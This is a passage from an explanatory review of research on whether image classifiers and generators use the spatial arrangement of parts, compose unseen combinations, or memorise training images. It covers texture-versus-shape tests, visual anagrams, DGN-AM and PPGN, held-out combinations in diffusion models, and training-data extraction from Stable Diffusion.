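VGG-16 classified 90.1% of the original images correctly and 79.4% of the texturised ones, while people found the texturised images much harder. This is striking because VGG-16, like CaffeNet, ends in layers with separate weights for every position, so it could have learned where parts belong. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) cites a similar finding by Gatys and colleagues, that a linear classifier using only such sums was almost as accurate as the network they came from.

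The test is lenient, since the algorithm preserves the kind of features that a network like VGG-16 computes. It also does not work for ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons that are not fully understood. Brendel and Bethge suggest that stronger interactions between distant parts in these networks may explain the failure. If so, the result for VGG-16 may not apply to ResNets and DenseNets.

### Texture against shape

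An image can also put the two kinds of information in conflict. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers mapped the networks' answers to the same categories, then calculated what fraction of the answers matching either the shape or the texture matched the shape.

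| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks preferred texture because it was useful for classifying ImageNet photographs. To test this, they repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images followed shape in 81% of its decisions, compared with 22% for one trained on the originals. They also trained and tested a BagNet with patches 9 pixels wide on each set of images separately. Its top-five accuracy was 70.0% on the originals and 10.0% on the repainted images, while ResNet-50's fell from 92.9% to 79.0%. A network of the same design can therefore learn to rely on shape when local texture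 is no longer enough.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question how much these percentages mean, because a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Low rates are realistic for these images. When the researchers counted answers from the full list of categories, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks recognised the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. Human participants agreed less about the textures than about the shapes (0.29 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of people's preference for shape may reflect textures they could not recognise.

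Kim and colleagues replaced the conflict images with separate pictures for shape and texture, in categories that people can recognise from one or the other. The convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, a much smaller advantage for texture than with the conflict images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original conclusion altogether, after experiments that suppress one kind of feature at a time.

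Shape also differs from arrangement. An outline can help a network recognise a cat even if the network has no units for ears and paws, and a preference for texture does not rule out units that need their parts in the right places.

### A car unit with windows above wheels

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit of this kind, which detects cars in one of the later middle layers of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. The unit receives input from units for windows and wheels in earlier layers, and its weights favour windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom.

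The researchers could read this from the weights because a convolutional unit has a separate weight for each position in a small grid. Activity in the earlier unit at a given position raises the later unit's activation if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. In their example, the weights from a unit that detects short curves to one that detects longer curves form a curve of positive values, surrounded by small negative values or zeros. Some of these connections pass through an intermediate step, so the researchers multiplied the weights of the two steps together. The result is approximate because it leaves out the replacement of negative values with zero.

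Suppose such a unit's weights for windows are +1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, and its weights for wheels are the reverse. An upright car with one active window position and one active wheel position gives 1 + 1 = 2. The same car upside down gives −1 − 1 = −2, which the network replaces with 0. If all the weights were +1, both pictures would give 2, and the unit would respond only to the presence of the parts.

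Olah and colleagues found a similar dependence on position in units for dog heads. One set of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. Other units combine the two directions only at the end. The researchers were surprised, because the network could simply have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They add that some of these parts also influence the later head units without passing through the left and right versions, so a jumble might still activate those units to some extent.

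GoogLeNet is also one of the networks that preferred texture in the conflict images. The two findings are compatible, because a category's score draws on many units and only some of them may depend on arrangement. The car unit's weights also apply to positions within the area it covers, not to the car's position in the photograph. The network could record the layout of a car and still largely ignore where the car is in relation to the road and the houses. The weights alone do not show how much the final score would fall if the windows and wheels changed places.

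### The same sixteen pieces, two animals

Many current networks depend strongly on how parts are arranged. The best evidence is a test in which the two pictures to be recognised consist of exactly the same pieces. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to make 72 pairs of animal pictures. Each picture consists of 16 square pieces, and rearranging them turns, for example, a wolf into an elephant. At each step of removing noise, the model made one prediction for the original arrangement and another for the rearranged version. The program then combined the two predictions, so that the same pieces gradually came to fit both animals.

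A network gets a pair of pictures right only if it recognises the animal in each, out of nine categories. Random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%. A classifier that only added up evidence from the pieces, regardless of order, would never succeed, because it would give the same answer for both pictures.

The researchers tested 86 networks, including the following:

| Network | Training | Pairs recognised |
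|---|---|---|
| BagNet, patches of 33 pixels | category labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | category labels | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | category labels | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | photographs without labels | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | images with text | 77.78% |

The best networks came close to the human score. SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 74.96% and 76.35%, yet SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. Neither the transformer design alone nor accuracy explains the high scores, and how a network is trained seems to matter more. Learning from text may help. In a small experiment, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language to the training of image classifiers shifted their decisions from texture towards shape. But text is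 not necessary for a high score, because DINOv2 learned from images alone.

The anagram results also confirm that favouring shape is different from using the arrangement of parts. Training on repainted photographs made networks favour shape much more strongly in the conflict images but hardly improved their scores on the anagrams.

The networks may recognise the animals by small features that arise where two pieces meet. Doshi and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that BagNets, which are very good at detecting small features, perform close to chance on the anagrams. This is not decisive, since the anagrams look like paintings and BagNets trained on ordinary photographs do badly on painted images. In the tests by Geirhos and colleagues, a BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide had a top-five accuracy of 4.2% on the repainted photographs.

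A further experiment answers the objection better. DINOv2 divides each image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. The score on the anagrams fell sharply when the researchers let each patch in a middle layer exchange information only with patches at most two steps away, but changed little or not at all when they allowed only exchanges with more distant patches. One would expect the opposite if the features along the joins had been responsible for the score.

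The researchers also compared the numbers that networks compute for pictures. In the final layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring transformer, the numbers for a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces were no more similar than those for a wolf and an elephant made of different pieces. In the last layer of ResNet-50, shared pieces still made the numbers more similar.

How well a network uses arrangement also depends on the test. DINOv2 is among the best networks on the anagrams. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) used another test of sensitivity to global structure, and there DINOv2 did significantly worse than transformers trained to match images with captions and transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

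A piece of an anagram that forms the wolf's ear may be a fragment of the elephant's back, so the pieces are not parts in the sense of ears or legs. Doshi and colleagues say that their test concerns the configuration of whole objects and does not directly examine how networks build objects from parts. The test shows that some networks combine information across the whole picture, but not that they have learned where an ear belongs.

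### Rearranged scenes

All these experiments concern objects, whose parts have a strict arrangement. A car's wheels, for example, belong under its body. Scenes allow more freedom. A lamp can stand on either side of a bed, and a picnic table can be in front of the trees or between them, though the table still has to stand on the ground. Learning arrangement probably helps a classifier less when it is trained on scene labels than when it is trained on objects, so the car unit is weak evidence that a ballroom unit responds to layout.

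*Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (Lam, Li and Lyu, 2026) gives some direct evidence from 300 furnished rooms that six programs had generated from written descriptions. The researchers made a second version of each room by moving and turning every object. They used 19 evaluators, mostly networks that score how well a picture matches a text, to compare each version with the description. A score that ignored arrangement would favour the original about 50% of the time. No evaluator favoured it more than 71% of the time, with ties counted as half.

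The evaluators were better at detecting missing or unsuitable objects. Lam and colleagues also removed half the objects from each room, removed all but the largest, or replaced the objects with poorly matching ones. Averaged over these three kinds of damage and the moved objects, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, one of the best evaluators, rated the original higher in 78% of cases. Its score for moved objects was at most 71%, so its average for the other three must have been about 80% or more.

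The comparison may understate what these networks know about layout. The pictures showed the rooms from above, which makes it hard to tell whether a lamp stands on a table or floats over it. Some of the original rooms may also have been badly arranged, in which case moving the furniture would do less harm.

Information about arrangement can also be sought in models that answer questions about images, where an image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers and passes the lists to a language model. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled the lists on their way to the language model in LLaVA 1.5, and accuracy on several sets of questions fell only slightly. The model may treat a picture as an unordered collection of patches, or the encoder may already have included each patch's position in its numbers, which shuffling would not remove. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable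 Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation. It removed the information about order from the encoder's output, and answers to spatial questions became significantly worse.

*What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) describes a test that scrambles images of places for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Scrambling changes the layout, but it also cuts objects apart, adds unnatural edges and produces images unlike those in training. The paper therefore treats a changed answer as sensitivity to layout, but not as evidence that the network reasons about space.

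*Stranger Things* (2026) leaves the images intact and asks whether networks recognise an object better when it normally appears in a fixed position relative to another. For each pair of objects, the researchers measured how varied the direction from one to the other is in a large collection of photographs, using the normalised entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log n,

where pₖ is the share of photographs in which the second object lies in direction k, and n is the number of directions. If a rider is always above the horse, H is 0. If all directions are equally common, H is 1. A network that relies on typical arrangements might recognise objects better when H is low. For DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, the correlation between H and recognition was −0.09 on one version of the benchmark and 0.10 on an earlier version, and neither differed reliably from zero.

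This test is indirect, because pairs with a fixed arrangement also differ from other pairs in how often they occur together. The researchers say a direct test would show the same two objects once in their usual arrangement and once in an unusual one, and they leave it to future work.

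## Asking for combinations absent from the training data

Researchers can show a classifier an unusual arrangement of objects or ask a generator to draw one. Nguyen and colleagues did the latter when they had DGN-AM activate two output units at once, which produced the image of a brambling on a dining table.

### Two units at once

The obvious method is to add the two activations and search for the code that gives the largest sum. Nguyen and colleagues found that one unit then often dominates the search. If "bell pepper" is easier to activate than "candle", the picture shows a pepper and no candle. As a made-up example, suppose a picture of one large pepper gives the pepper unit 20 and the candle unit 0, while a picture of both objects gives each unit 9. The sums are 20 and 18, so the search selects the picture of the pepper alone.

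The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for any difference between the two activations:

h* = argmax [a₁(G(h)) + a₂(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ − γ‖a₁(G(h)) − a₂(G(h))‖],

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. With γ = 0.5, and leaving aside the small penalty on the code's length, the pepper alone now scores 20 − 10 = 10, while the picture of both objects still scores 18.

The formula asks for two active units, which is not the same as two objects. Nguyen and colleagues describe four kinds of result:

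| Kind of result | Examples |
|---|---|
| One object in the colours of the other | goldfish and brambling: a red brambling; spider monkey and brambling: a yellow spider monkey |
| An unrealistic mixture | gazelle and brambling: a brambling with horns; scuba diver and brambling: a brambling under water |
| One coherent picture with both | dining table and brambling: the bird on the table; apron and brambling: an apron with the bird printed on it |
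| A new view of one category | American lobster and candles: people eating lobster from a plate |

The lobster dinner may not have required any combining. Photographs of lobsters on plates are common, some of them probably taken by candlelight, and the search may have just found that kind of picture because it activated both units. The red brambling is also weak evidence, because ImageNet has a category for the house finch, and male house finches have red heads and breasts.

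The horned brambling is harder to explain in this way. No photograph shows a finch with a gazelle's horns, so a generator that could only reproduce or slightly vary its training photographs could not have drawn one. The knowledge of the whole could not have come from the classifier either, as it could have for the picnic areas, because the classifier had no category for horned finches. It provided two separate targets, and the generator produced one picture that satisfied both.

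Nguyen and colleagues do not count the pairs that failed, so the success rate is unknown. They present the pictures partly as art and leave readers to judge them.

### Captions as instructions

Activating two units gives no control over how the objects combine, whereas a sentence can specify a colour, a quantity or a position. In their work on PPGN, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the steering classifier with LRCN, a network that writes captions. It had learned from Microsoft COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. LRCN normally receives an image and predicts a caption word by word. Here the researchers fixed the caption and let the search change the code until the generator's image made that caption probable. The search thus tries to raise

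log p(caption | x) = Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, x),

where wᵢ is the caption's i-th word.

The generator often drew what the caption described, such as a red car or a blue one, or oranges or a pile of oranges. These requests tested control more than novelty, since ImageNet has many cars in both colours and a category for oranges. The images were worse than those for single categories, and some were unrecognisable even though LRCN assigned the caption a high probability.

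PPGN drew "people" and "giraffe" badly, and ImageNet has no category for either. The missing categories alone don't explain this, because PPGN drew "woman", "silhouette" and "tarmac" reasonably well, and ImageNet lacks categories for those too.

The generator may have lacked the parts needed for the giraffe's neck, but that explanation is not plausible for people, who appear in ImageNet holding fish, lifting dumbbells and wearing swimming trunks. Strict anatomy is a better explanation for people, because a misplaced eye makes a face look wrong immediately, while a tree with a misplaced branch still looks like a tree. A shortage of material also cannot explain why DGN-AM drew animal faces badly, since 120 of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds. A giraffe has both an unusual part and a strict anatomy, so the failure to draw one does not show which of the two mattered.

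The steering may also have contributed to the failure. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gradients from 10 to 15 words may conflict with one another, that LRCN is easily fooled, and that the gradient may weaken on its way back through so many layers. Another possible problem is that LRCN works from the output layer of an AlexNet, which has one number for each of 1,000 ImageNet categories. None of those categories is for giraffes, so LRCN's gradients may never have steered the generator clearly towards one.

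### An early generator that learned from captions

A generator that learns from captions directly does not need a second network to interpret them. *Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues, 2015) described such a generator, alignDRAW, a year before PPGN. It starts with an empty canvas and adds to it in steps. At each step it computes a weight for every word of the caption, so that some words influence the next addition more than others. The researchers trained it on 82,783 COCO photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, each with at least five captions. Another network then sharpened the blurry results.

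"Generating Images from Captions with Attention" tested its network by changing single words in captions. All the school buses in the training captions are yellow, but the network also produced something resembling a school bus in red, green and blue. It could also change a blue sky to a rainy one and dry grass to green grass. The paper then tested scenes that are very unlikely to occur, such as "A stop sign is flying in blue skies", a herd of elephants in the air, an open toilet seat in a field and a person skiing in a sandy desert. It described the resulting images as reasonable.

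At this size, however, the requests are easy to meet. The whole image has 1,024 pixels, so a flying stop sign is a reddish patch on a blue background. The training photographs also included buses in other colours, and a red school bus 20 pixels long looks much like any other red bus. When the researchers swapped "cat" and "dog" in a caption, they could hardly tell which animal the network had drawn. Mansimov and colleagues conclude that the network generally changed the image correctly as long as the training set contained some similar pattern. In one caption, though, replacing "beach" with "sun" made no visible difference.

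The researchers relied on the improbable scenes being unlikely to appear in the training data. Nobody had removed images of skiers in deserts from COCO, so it could include a photograph of someone skiing down a dune.

### Withholding a combination on purpose

Later text-to-image models produced far better pictures but remained unpredictable. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used diffusion model, for animals in unusual colours. It could draw such lizards and goldfish, but when asked for coloured pandas, it changed the background or the lighting instead of the panda. They suspected that it had not been trained on pandas of different colours, which is difficult to check in such a large training set. They therefore trained small diffusion models on simple drawings and chose which combinations to leave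 out.

Each drawing shows one object with three properties: shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The model receives each request as three numbers, each 0 or 1, so misreading the wording cannot cause a failure. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough to show the effect of each property separately. One is the starting point, and each of the other three changes one property of it.

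| Combination | In training? | Properties to change from the nearest training combination |
|---|---|---|
| Large red circle | yes | 0 |
| Large red triangle | yes | 0 |
| Large blue circle | yes | 0 |
| Small red circle | yes | 0 |
| Large blue triangle | no | 1 |
| Small red triangle | no | 1 |
| Small blue circle | no | 1 |
| Small blue triangle | no | 2 |

The small blue triangle is the hardest request. Among the training examples, the large red triangle shares only its shape, the large blue circle only its colour and the small red circle only its size. A model that returned the nearest training example would get at least two properties wrong. To get all three right, a model must have learned each property separately.

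The diffusion models managed this and learned the combinations in the order shown in the last column. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth epoch (one epoch is one pass through the training data). Until about the tenth epoch, most objects were red, the more common colour in training. The model drew blue objects for the combinations one change away around the 20th epoch, and the small blue triangle around the 40th.

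This last ability appeared quite suddenly, which the researchers attribute to the need to get every property right. They trained a separate classifier for each property and multiplied the probabilities that each property was correct. Suppose the classifiers give 0.9 for shape, 0.9 for size and 0.1 for colour. The product is 0.08, while the average is 0.63. If the colour probability then rises to 0.9, the average increases by less than half, to 0.9, but the product increases ninefold, to 0.73. So some of the suddenness comes from the scoring method. The method is still sensible, because a small red triangle is the wrong picture when the request is for a blue one.

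Okawa and colleagues also give a simple model of the effect. If a network has a probability p of acquiring each of n abilities at every step, and never loses one, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, the probability that a single ability is present after ten steps is 0.65, but the probability that all three are present is only 0.28. After 30 steps, these probabilities rise to 0.96 and 0.88. The formula treats the abilities as independent and equally easy to learn, which was not quite true of the experiment, where colour lagged well behind shape and size.

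Success also depended on how the training examples were distributed. The model began learning to change colours with about ten examples of large blue circles, but it needed more examples of large red triangles to begin learning to change shapes. In another experiment, one of the three numbers in the request had the value 1 only in examples of small triangles. The model then drew small triangles when the researchers asked for small circles. Further training on some of the missing combinations did not fix this. The model either kept drawing triangles or lost what it had learned before.

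The order of learning held only partly on photographs of faces, where the properties were gender, smiling and hair colour. The model learned one held-out combination before the training combinations. The researchers attribute this to an imbalance between women and men in the photographs.

The models in these experiments produced the missing combination, which, at least for the drawings, was "never seen" in the strictest sense. But they combined properties of a single object, such as the shape and colour of a blue circle. A picnic area requires several objects in suitable places, such as a table under a tree, and these experiments don't show that the models can arrange them.

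### Abilities that ordinary requests do not reach

A model that fails to draw a held-out combination may be unable to draw it, or may be able to draw it but fail to connect the request with that ability. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found a way to distinguish these cases in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained diffusion models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and held out small blue circles.

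Early in training, a request for a small blue circle produced something close to one of the training combinations. Which one depended on how visible each property was. The researchers call this the concept signal and define it as

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|,

where z is the list of properties, zᵢ is one of them and G(z) here is the drawing with those properties. The signal is large if a small change in the property changes the pixels a great deal. The models learned colour faster when the red and the blue differed more, and size faster when the large and small circles differed more. Until they had learned both, their pictures resembled the training combination that was correct in the more visible property.

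The researchers saved copies of a model during training and tried to get small blue circles from them in three ways. First, they made an ordinary request. Second, they strengthened the component of the model's internal numbers that corresponds to "blue". Third, they exaggerated the colour in the request, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Across five training runs, ordinary requests reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others. The other two methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

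Pushing the model harder towards blue did not produce small blue circles before about 6,000 steps, so something in the model must have changed at that point. The push may also have helped by offsetting any tendency to draw red circles. In a further test, Park and colleagues took the part of the finished model that processes requests and inserted it into earlier copies. These copies could then draw small blue circles from about the same point in training as with the other two methods. By then the model could evidently draw the combination but still had to learn which request should produce it.

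In an experiment with photographs of faces, the researchers left women wearing hats out of the training data. Strengthening the model's internal component for hats produced pictures of women wearing hats, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 training steps. Ordinary requests still produced women without hats after two million steps.

Vague captions can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but deleted the word "red" from some of the triangle captions. When they asked for a blue triangle, models trained on complete captions drew a blue one. As they deleted the word more often, the triangle turned purple and finally red, because the model had learned to treat redness as part of being a triangle. With "red" missing from half of the triangle captions, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps,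 whereas exaggerated requests succeeded after about 1,000. They compare the failure with an advanced image generator of the time that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. People seldom mention in a caption that a strawberry is red.

These findings make PPGN's giraffe harder to interpret, because a failed request is poor evidence that a generator lacks an ability. DGN-AM has an advantage here because its search does not depend on the generator having learned what a request means. It adjusts the code directly, much as Park and colleagues adjusted the internal numbers.

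### A whole style withheld

Researchers can also withhold a style from the training data. In *Sensory Optimization*, Evans (2019) asked whether people need an inborn sense for art, or experience of it, to recognise a horse in a drawing. In the 1960s, two psychologists kept their son away from pictures, though not perfectly, until he was 19 months old, and he recognised the first line drawings he saw. Researchers can run this experiment more thoroughly on a neural network, because they can choose everything it learns from. Evans noted that nobody had yet done this systematically, but argued that existing techniques already suggested the answer.

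His main examples use classifiers trained on ImageNet. Deep Dream, a variant of feature visualisation, changes a photograph to increase the activity of a whole layer instead of one unit. Applied to a picture of meatballs, it produced a mass of dogs' heads. Style transfer combines the content of one image, x_c, with the style of another, x_s, by searching for

x* = argmin [u · L_content(x, x_c) + v · L_style(x, x_s)],

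where u and v are weights. The content term compares activations in a later layer of the classifier. The style term compares which features occur together, regardless of where they are, in the same way as the texture synthesis of Gatys and colleagues. For a dog in the style of a crayon drawing, the classifier has to respond to crayon strokes much as it does to a photograph of a dog, even though it learned from very few drawings.

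The search is designed to produce this response, so the picture might trigger it without looking like a dog, as static can. Evans replies that people also recognise the dog. He also acknowledges weaker evidence. YOLO, a network that finds objects in photographs, did fairly well on European paintings but clearly worse than people, and in one painting a later version labelled human figures "stop sign" and "frisbee". Networks trained on ImageNet are also not completely deprived of art, because the dataset contains some on book covers and jigsaw puzzles, and photographers choose and frame their pictures for human viewers. In style transfer, the user supplies a work of art, so the network does not have to invent a style.

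In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) restricted the training data much more strictly, though for a generator instead of a classifier. They started with a large collection of captioned photographs and removed any picture whose caption mentioned art or which an automatic comparison found too similar to art-related terms, leaving 9.11 million. In samples of 10,000 that they inspected by hand, the share with some kind of art fell from 3.15% before filtering to about 0.7% after. At that rate, the full filtered set would still contain around 65,000 pictures with art. They found no paintings in the filtered sample, and most of the remaining art was sculptures, logos and installations. For comparison, they estimate that 32.9% of the images in a collection used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork.

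They then trained a diffusion model from scratch on the filtered photographs. Even the part that reads the captions had been trained only on text. That text may have included the word "cubism", but this part had no image to connect with it.

To teach this model a style, the researchers collected between 9 and 50 paintings by each of 17 artists and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each artist. The training minimises

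L = L_style + 50 · L_content.

The first term makes the model better at removing noise from the artist's paintings when the caption ends in a phrase that stands for the style. The second penalises the adapted model for departing from the original when that phrase is absent, so that it learns the style separately from the subjects of the paintings.

For matching an artist's style, 76.2% of participants preferred the adapted model's pictures to those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 when it received only the artist's name. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the adapted model had just been trained on the artist's paintings. Participants chose the adapted model only 31.5% of the time over StyleAligned, a method that transfers a style without training an adapter, when StyleAligned used Stable Diffusion. On the art-free model, StyleAligned's score for similarity of style fell from 0.47 to 0.22,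 below the adapter's 0.34. Training on photographs was therefore of limited use for matching a style without some training on paintings.

The experiment shows that the model can learn an artist's style from a few dozen paintings and apply it to subjects described in new captions, combining a known style with known content. To estimate where the results came from, Ren and colleagues searched for the training images that had most influenced each picture. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the five most influential images were all paintings, but for Matisse and Lichtenstein they were ordinary photographs.

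Evans's question remains open, because his test requires a network that has seen no art, and he excluded networks trained to generate images. Now that the filtered photographs exist, one could train an object classifier on them, give it paintings to recognise and look at its feature visualisations.

### Rare requests to current models

Large text-to-image models are trained on so many pictures that researchers mostly test them with rare combinations instead of absent ones. *RADIANCE* (2026) defines a combination as rare when its probability in the training data is close to zero, even though the model may have learned each component well. Its example is a dolphin with thorns. Ordinary dolphins are so common in the training data that the model tends to leave out the thorns, although it can draw thorns by themselves.

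*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar trouble with "a toad cheerleading" and also attributes it to frequencies in the training data. R2F, an earlier remedy, uses a language model to identify "bearded" as the unusual attribute in "a bearded apple" and suggest a common picture that has it, "a bearded person", to guide part of the drawing process. The 2026 paper criticises such methods for bringing in outside knowledge and neglecting what the image model can already do.

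There is some evidence that these models can do more than their ordinary output suggests. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) tested a method called TORA on Stable Diffusion 3.0 and FLUX, using a set of unusual requests called RareBench. TORA improved the results in every category, as rated by both human judges and the language model GPT-4o. This would fit Park and colleagues' finding that a model can have an ability before ordinary requests can bring it out. However, the training data in Park's study certainly contained no small blue circles, whereas the training pictures for Stable Diffusion and FLUX may have included a few that matched the rare requests.

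Some systems now handle such requests well. *SEDGE* (2026) describes a model that learns which image features depend on which parts of the description, so that it can recombine those features. With prompts such as "a peacock eating ice cream", its developers found it more faithful than QwenImage and about as good as GPT5.2, although it has only 1.6 billion parameters to QwenImage's 20 billion. When they removed the components that keep the dependencies few and separate, the model drew a whole bird where only wings were wanted, or left out the ice cream. The developers made these comparisons themselves, and the results do not rule out that a training picture showed a peacock with ice cream.

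*Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) presents the closest modern counterpart to DGN-AM, a generator trained on the images of ImageNet, which researchers can search. Although trained on these images, it can follow text by first turning it into a code. It drew a bonsai, for which ImageNet has no label, and a teapot on a mountain. For each picture, the researchers retrieved the five most similar ImageNet training images, using DINOv2 to measure similarity. They found several bonsai trees, so the generator had seen bonsai without a label. For the teapot on the mountain, they conclude that the generator had extracted features from different ImageNet pictures and recombined them.

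## How composed images are told apart from memorised ones

The usual way to check a generated picture for copying is to find the most similar training images, as the researchers did for the teapot on the mountain. Nguyen and colleagues had already done this for DGN-AM in 2016. This search can reveal a copy of a whole photograph, but a picture without a close match may still be made of copied pieces.

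### Looking for the closest photograph

For each synthetic image in their sample, such as one for "lipstick", Nguyen and colleagues looked for the most similar ImageNet photograph of the same category. They searched once by comparing pixels and once for each of CaffeNet's eight layers, by comparing that layer's outputs. They found no evidence that DGN-AM had memorised training photographs.

Comparing images at several layers makes sense because a comparison of pixels can miss an obvious copy. Suppose a photograph is a strip of four pixels, (0, 1, 0, 0), and a generator reproduces it shifted by one pixel, (0, 0, 1, 0). The squared differences between the two add up to 2. For a uniform grey strip, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the total is 0.75, so the grey strip counts as more similar to the photograph than the shifted copy does. Later layers depend less on exact positions, so comparisons there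 are more likely to reveal the shifted copy. At the last layer, however, the comparison uses only the 1,000 category scores, and two pictures with similar scores may have little else in common.

Nguyen and colleagues call searching within one category, about 1,300 photographs, a much harder test than searching the whole dataset of 1.3 million. The narrower search does avoid matches that share only a background colour. But the closest photograph in the whole dataset is always at least as close as the closest in one category, and a search of the "lipstick" photographs would miss a copy of a photograph labelled "face powder".

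They report no such comparison for the Places images. An image of a picnic area would have to be compared with all of ImageNet. Searching the picnic area photographs in Places as well could show whether the classifier had steered the generator towards one particular photograph.

Even a complete search would miss a picture made of copied pieces. Suppose two photographs of yards are 0.4 apart in every region, measured as the square root of the mean squared difference between pixels. If a generator joins the left half of one to the right half of the other, the new picture is √(0.5 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.28 from each. If it takes a quarter from each of four such photographs, the distance rises to 0.35, close to the 0.4 between unrelated yards, although every pixel is copied. Comparing pieces instead of whole pictures could help, but very small pieces match by accident, since patches of blue sky look much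 alike.

### The photographs that activate a unit most

In the PPGN paper, Nguyen and colleagues point out that DGN-AM's images closely resemble the training photographs that activate the category's unit most. For example, its images of the cardoon, a relative of the artichoke, are typically close-ups of a single plant against a green background, and differ only in details such as whether it has two flowers or three. The nine most activating photographs are similar, but randomly chosen photographs of cardoons vary much more.

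A resemblance between an image made to activate a unit and the photographs that activate it most is little evidence for or against memorisation. Whatever raises the unit's activation will be prominent in both, whether the unit adds up parts or compares its input with stored examples.

The lack of variety is more informative. In the invented-yards example, searches on the nearest-example unit end at different stored yards depending on where they start. DGN-AM often produces much the same picture from different random starts, which suggests that the unit has one dominant peak. The peak could be a prototype (a typical cardoon that matches no particular photograph) or a single stored photograph that is easier to reach than the others. A unit that sums its similarity to all its stored examples can also have a single peak. The results are therefore evidence against a unit with many separate, equally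 accessible exemplars, but not against exemplars in general.

PPGN produces more varied cardoons with a similar generator, so DGN-AM's lack of variety probably comes from its search rather than a limit of its generator.

### Classifiers that memorised their labels

The classifiers trained on 10% (about 130 photographs per category) and 25% of ImageNet provide another test. They had evidently memorised a lot, since they labelled all their training photographs correctly, whereas the well-trained CaffeNet labelled only 79.5% of its own correctly.

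These classifiers produced worse images than the well-trained network did. If memorising a photograph made it the image that activates the unit most, they should have produced clear pictures of individual training photographs. The generator should have been able to draw something close to those photographs, because it had learned from the whole of ImageNet. The images were probably worse because a classifier can memorise a photograph's label from a few distinguishing details, without storing enough to redraw the photograph. The result counts against the simplest exemplar account, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report comparing the images with the classifiers' training photographs, so they may have missed partial copies.

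### Training images recovered from diffusion models

Generators can certainly reproduce training images. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered some from Stable Diffusion, which had learned from 160 million captioned pictures. They measured the distance between images a and b as

d(a, b) = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / m),

where m is the number of colour values and each value lies between 0 and 1. A generated image counted as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training image. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG of medium quality changes it by about 0.02.

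The researchers selected the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures from each caption. A model that draws something new should produce different pictures from different random starts, so they looked for captions that gave at least ten nearly identical pictures. Among these they found 94 copies by the distance rule and another 13 by eye.

Repetition is stronger evidence of copying in a diffusion model, which is supposed to draw varied samples, than in DGN-AM. DGN-AM searches for the highest activation and can keep returning to the same peak whether or not that peak is a training photograph. Its cardoons would also look suspicious if judged by repetition, but they may repeat because of the search rather than copying.

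Most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. Nasr and colleagues searched specifically for duplicated images, so this figure overstates how much duplication is needed for a model to copy an image. Even 100 duplicates make up only about one in a million of the training images. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) also reports that removing duplicates reduces memorisation.

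A model can reproduce a training image even if it appeared only once. The researchers also tested Imagen, a larger model trained for longer on fewer pictures. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images, a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. It also reproduced three of the 500 training images that differed most from the rest, and each of those three appeared only once. The same test on 10,000 unusual images found no copies from Stable Diffusion.

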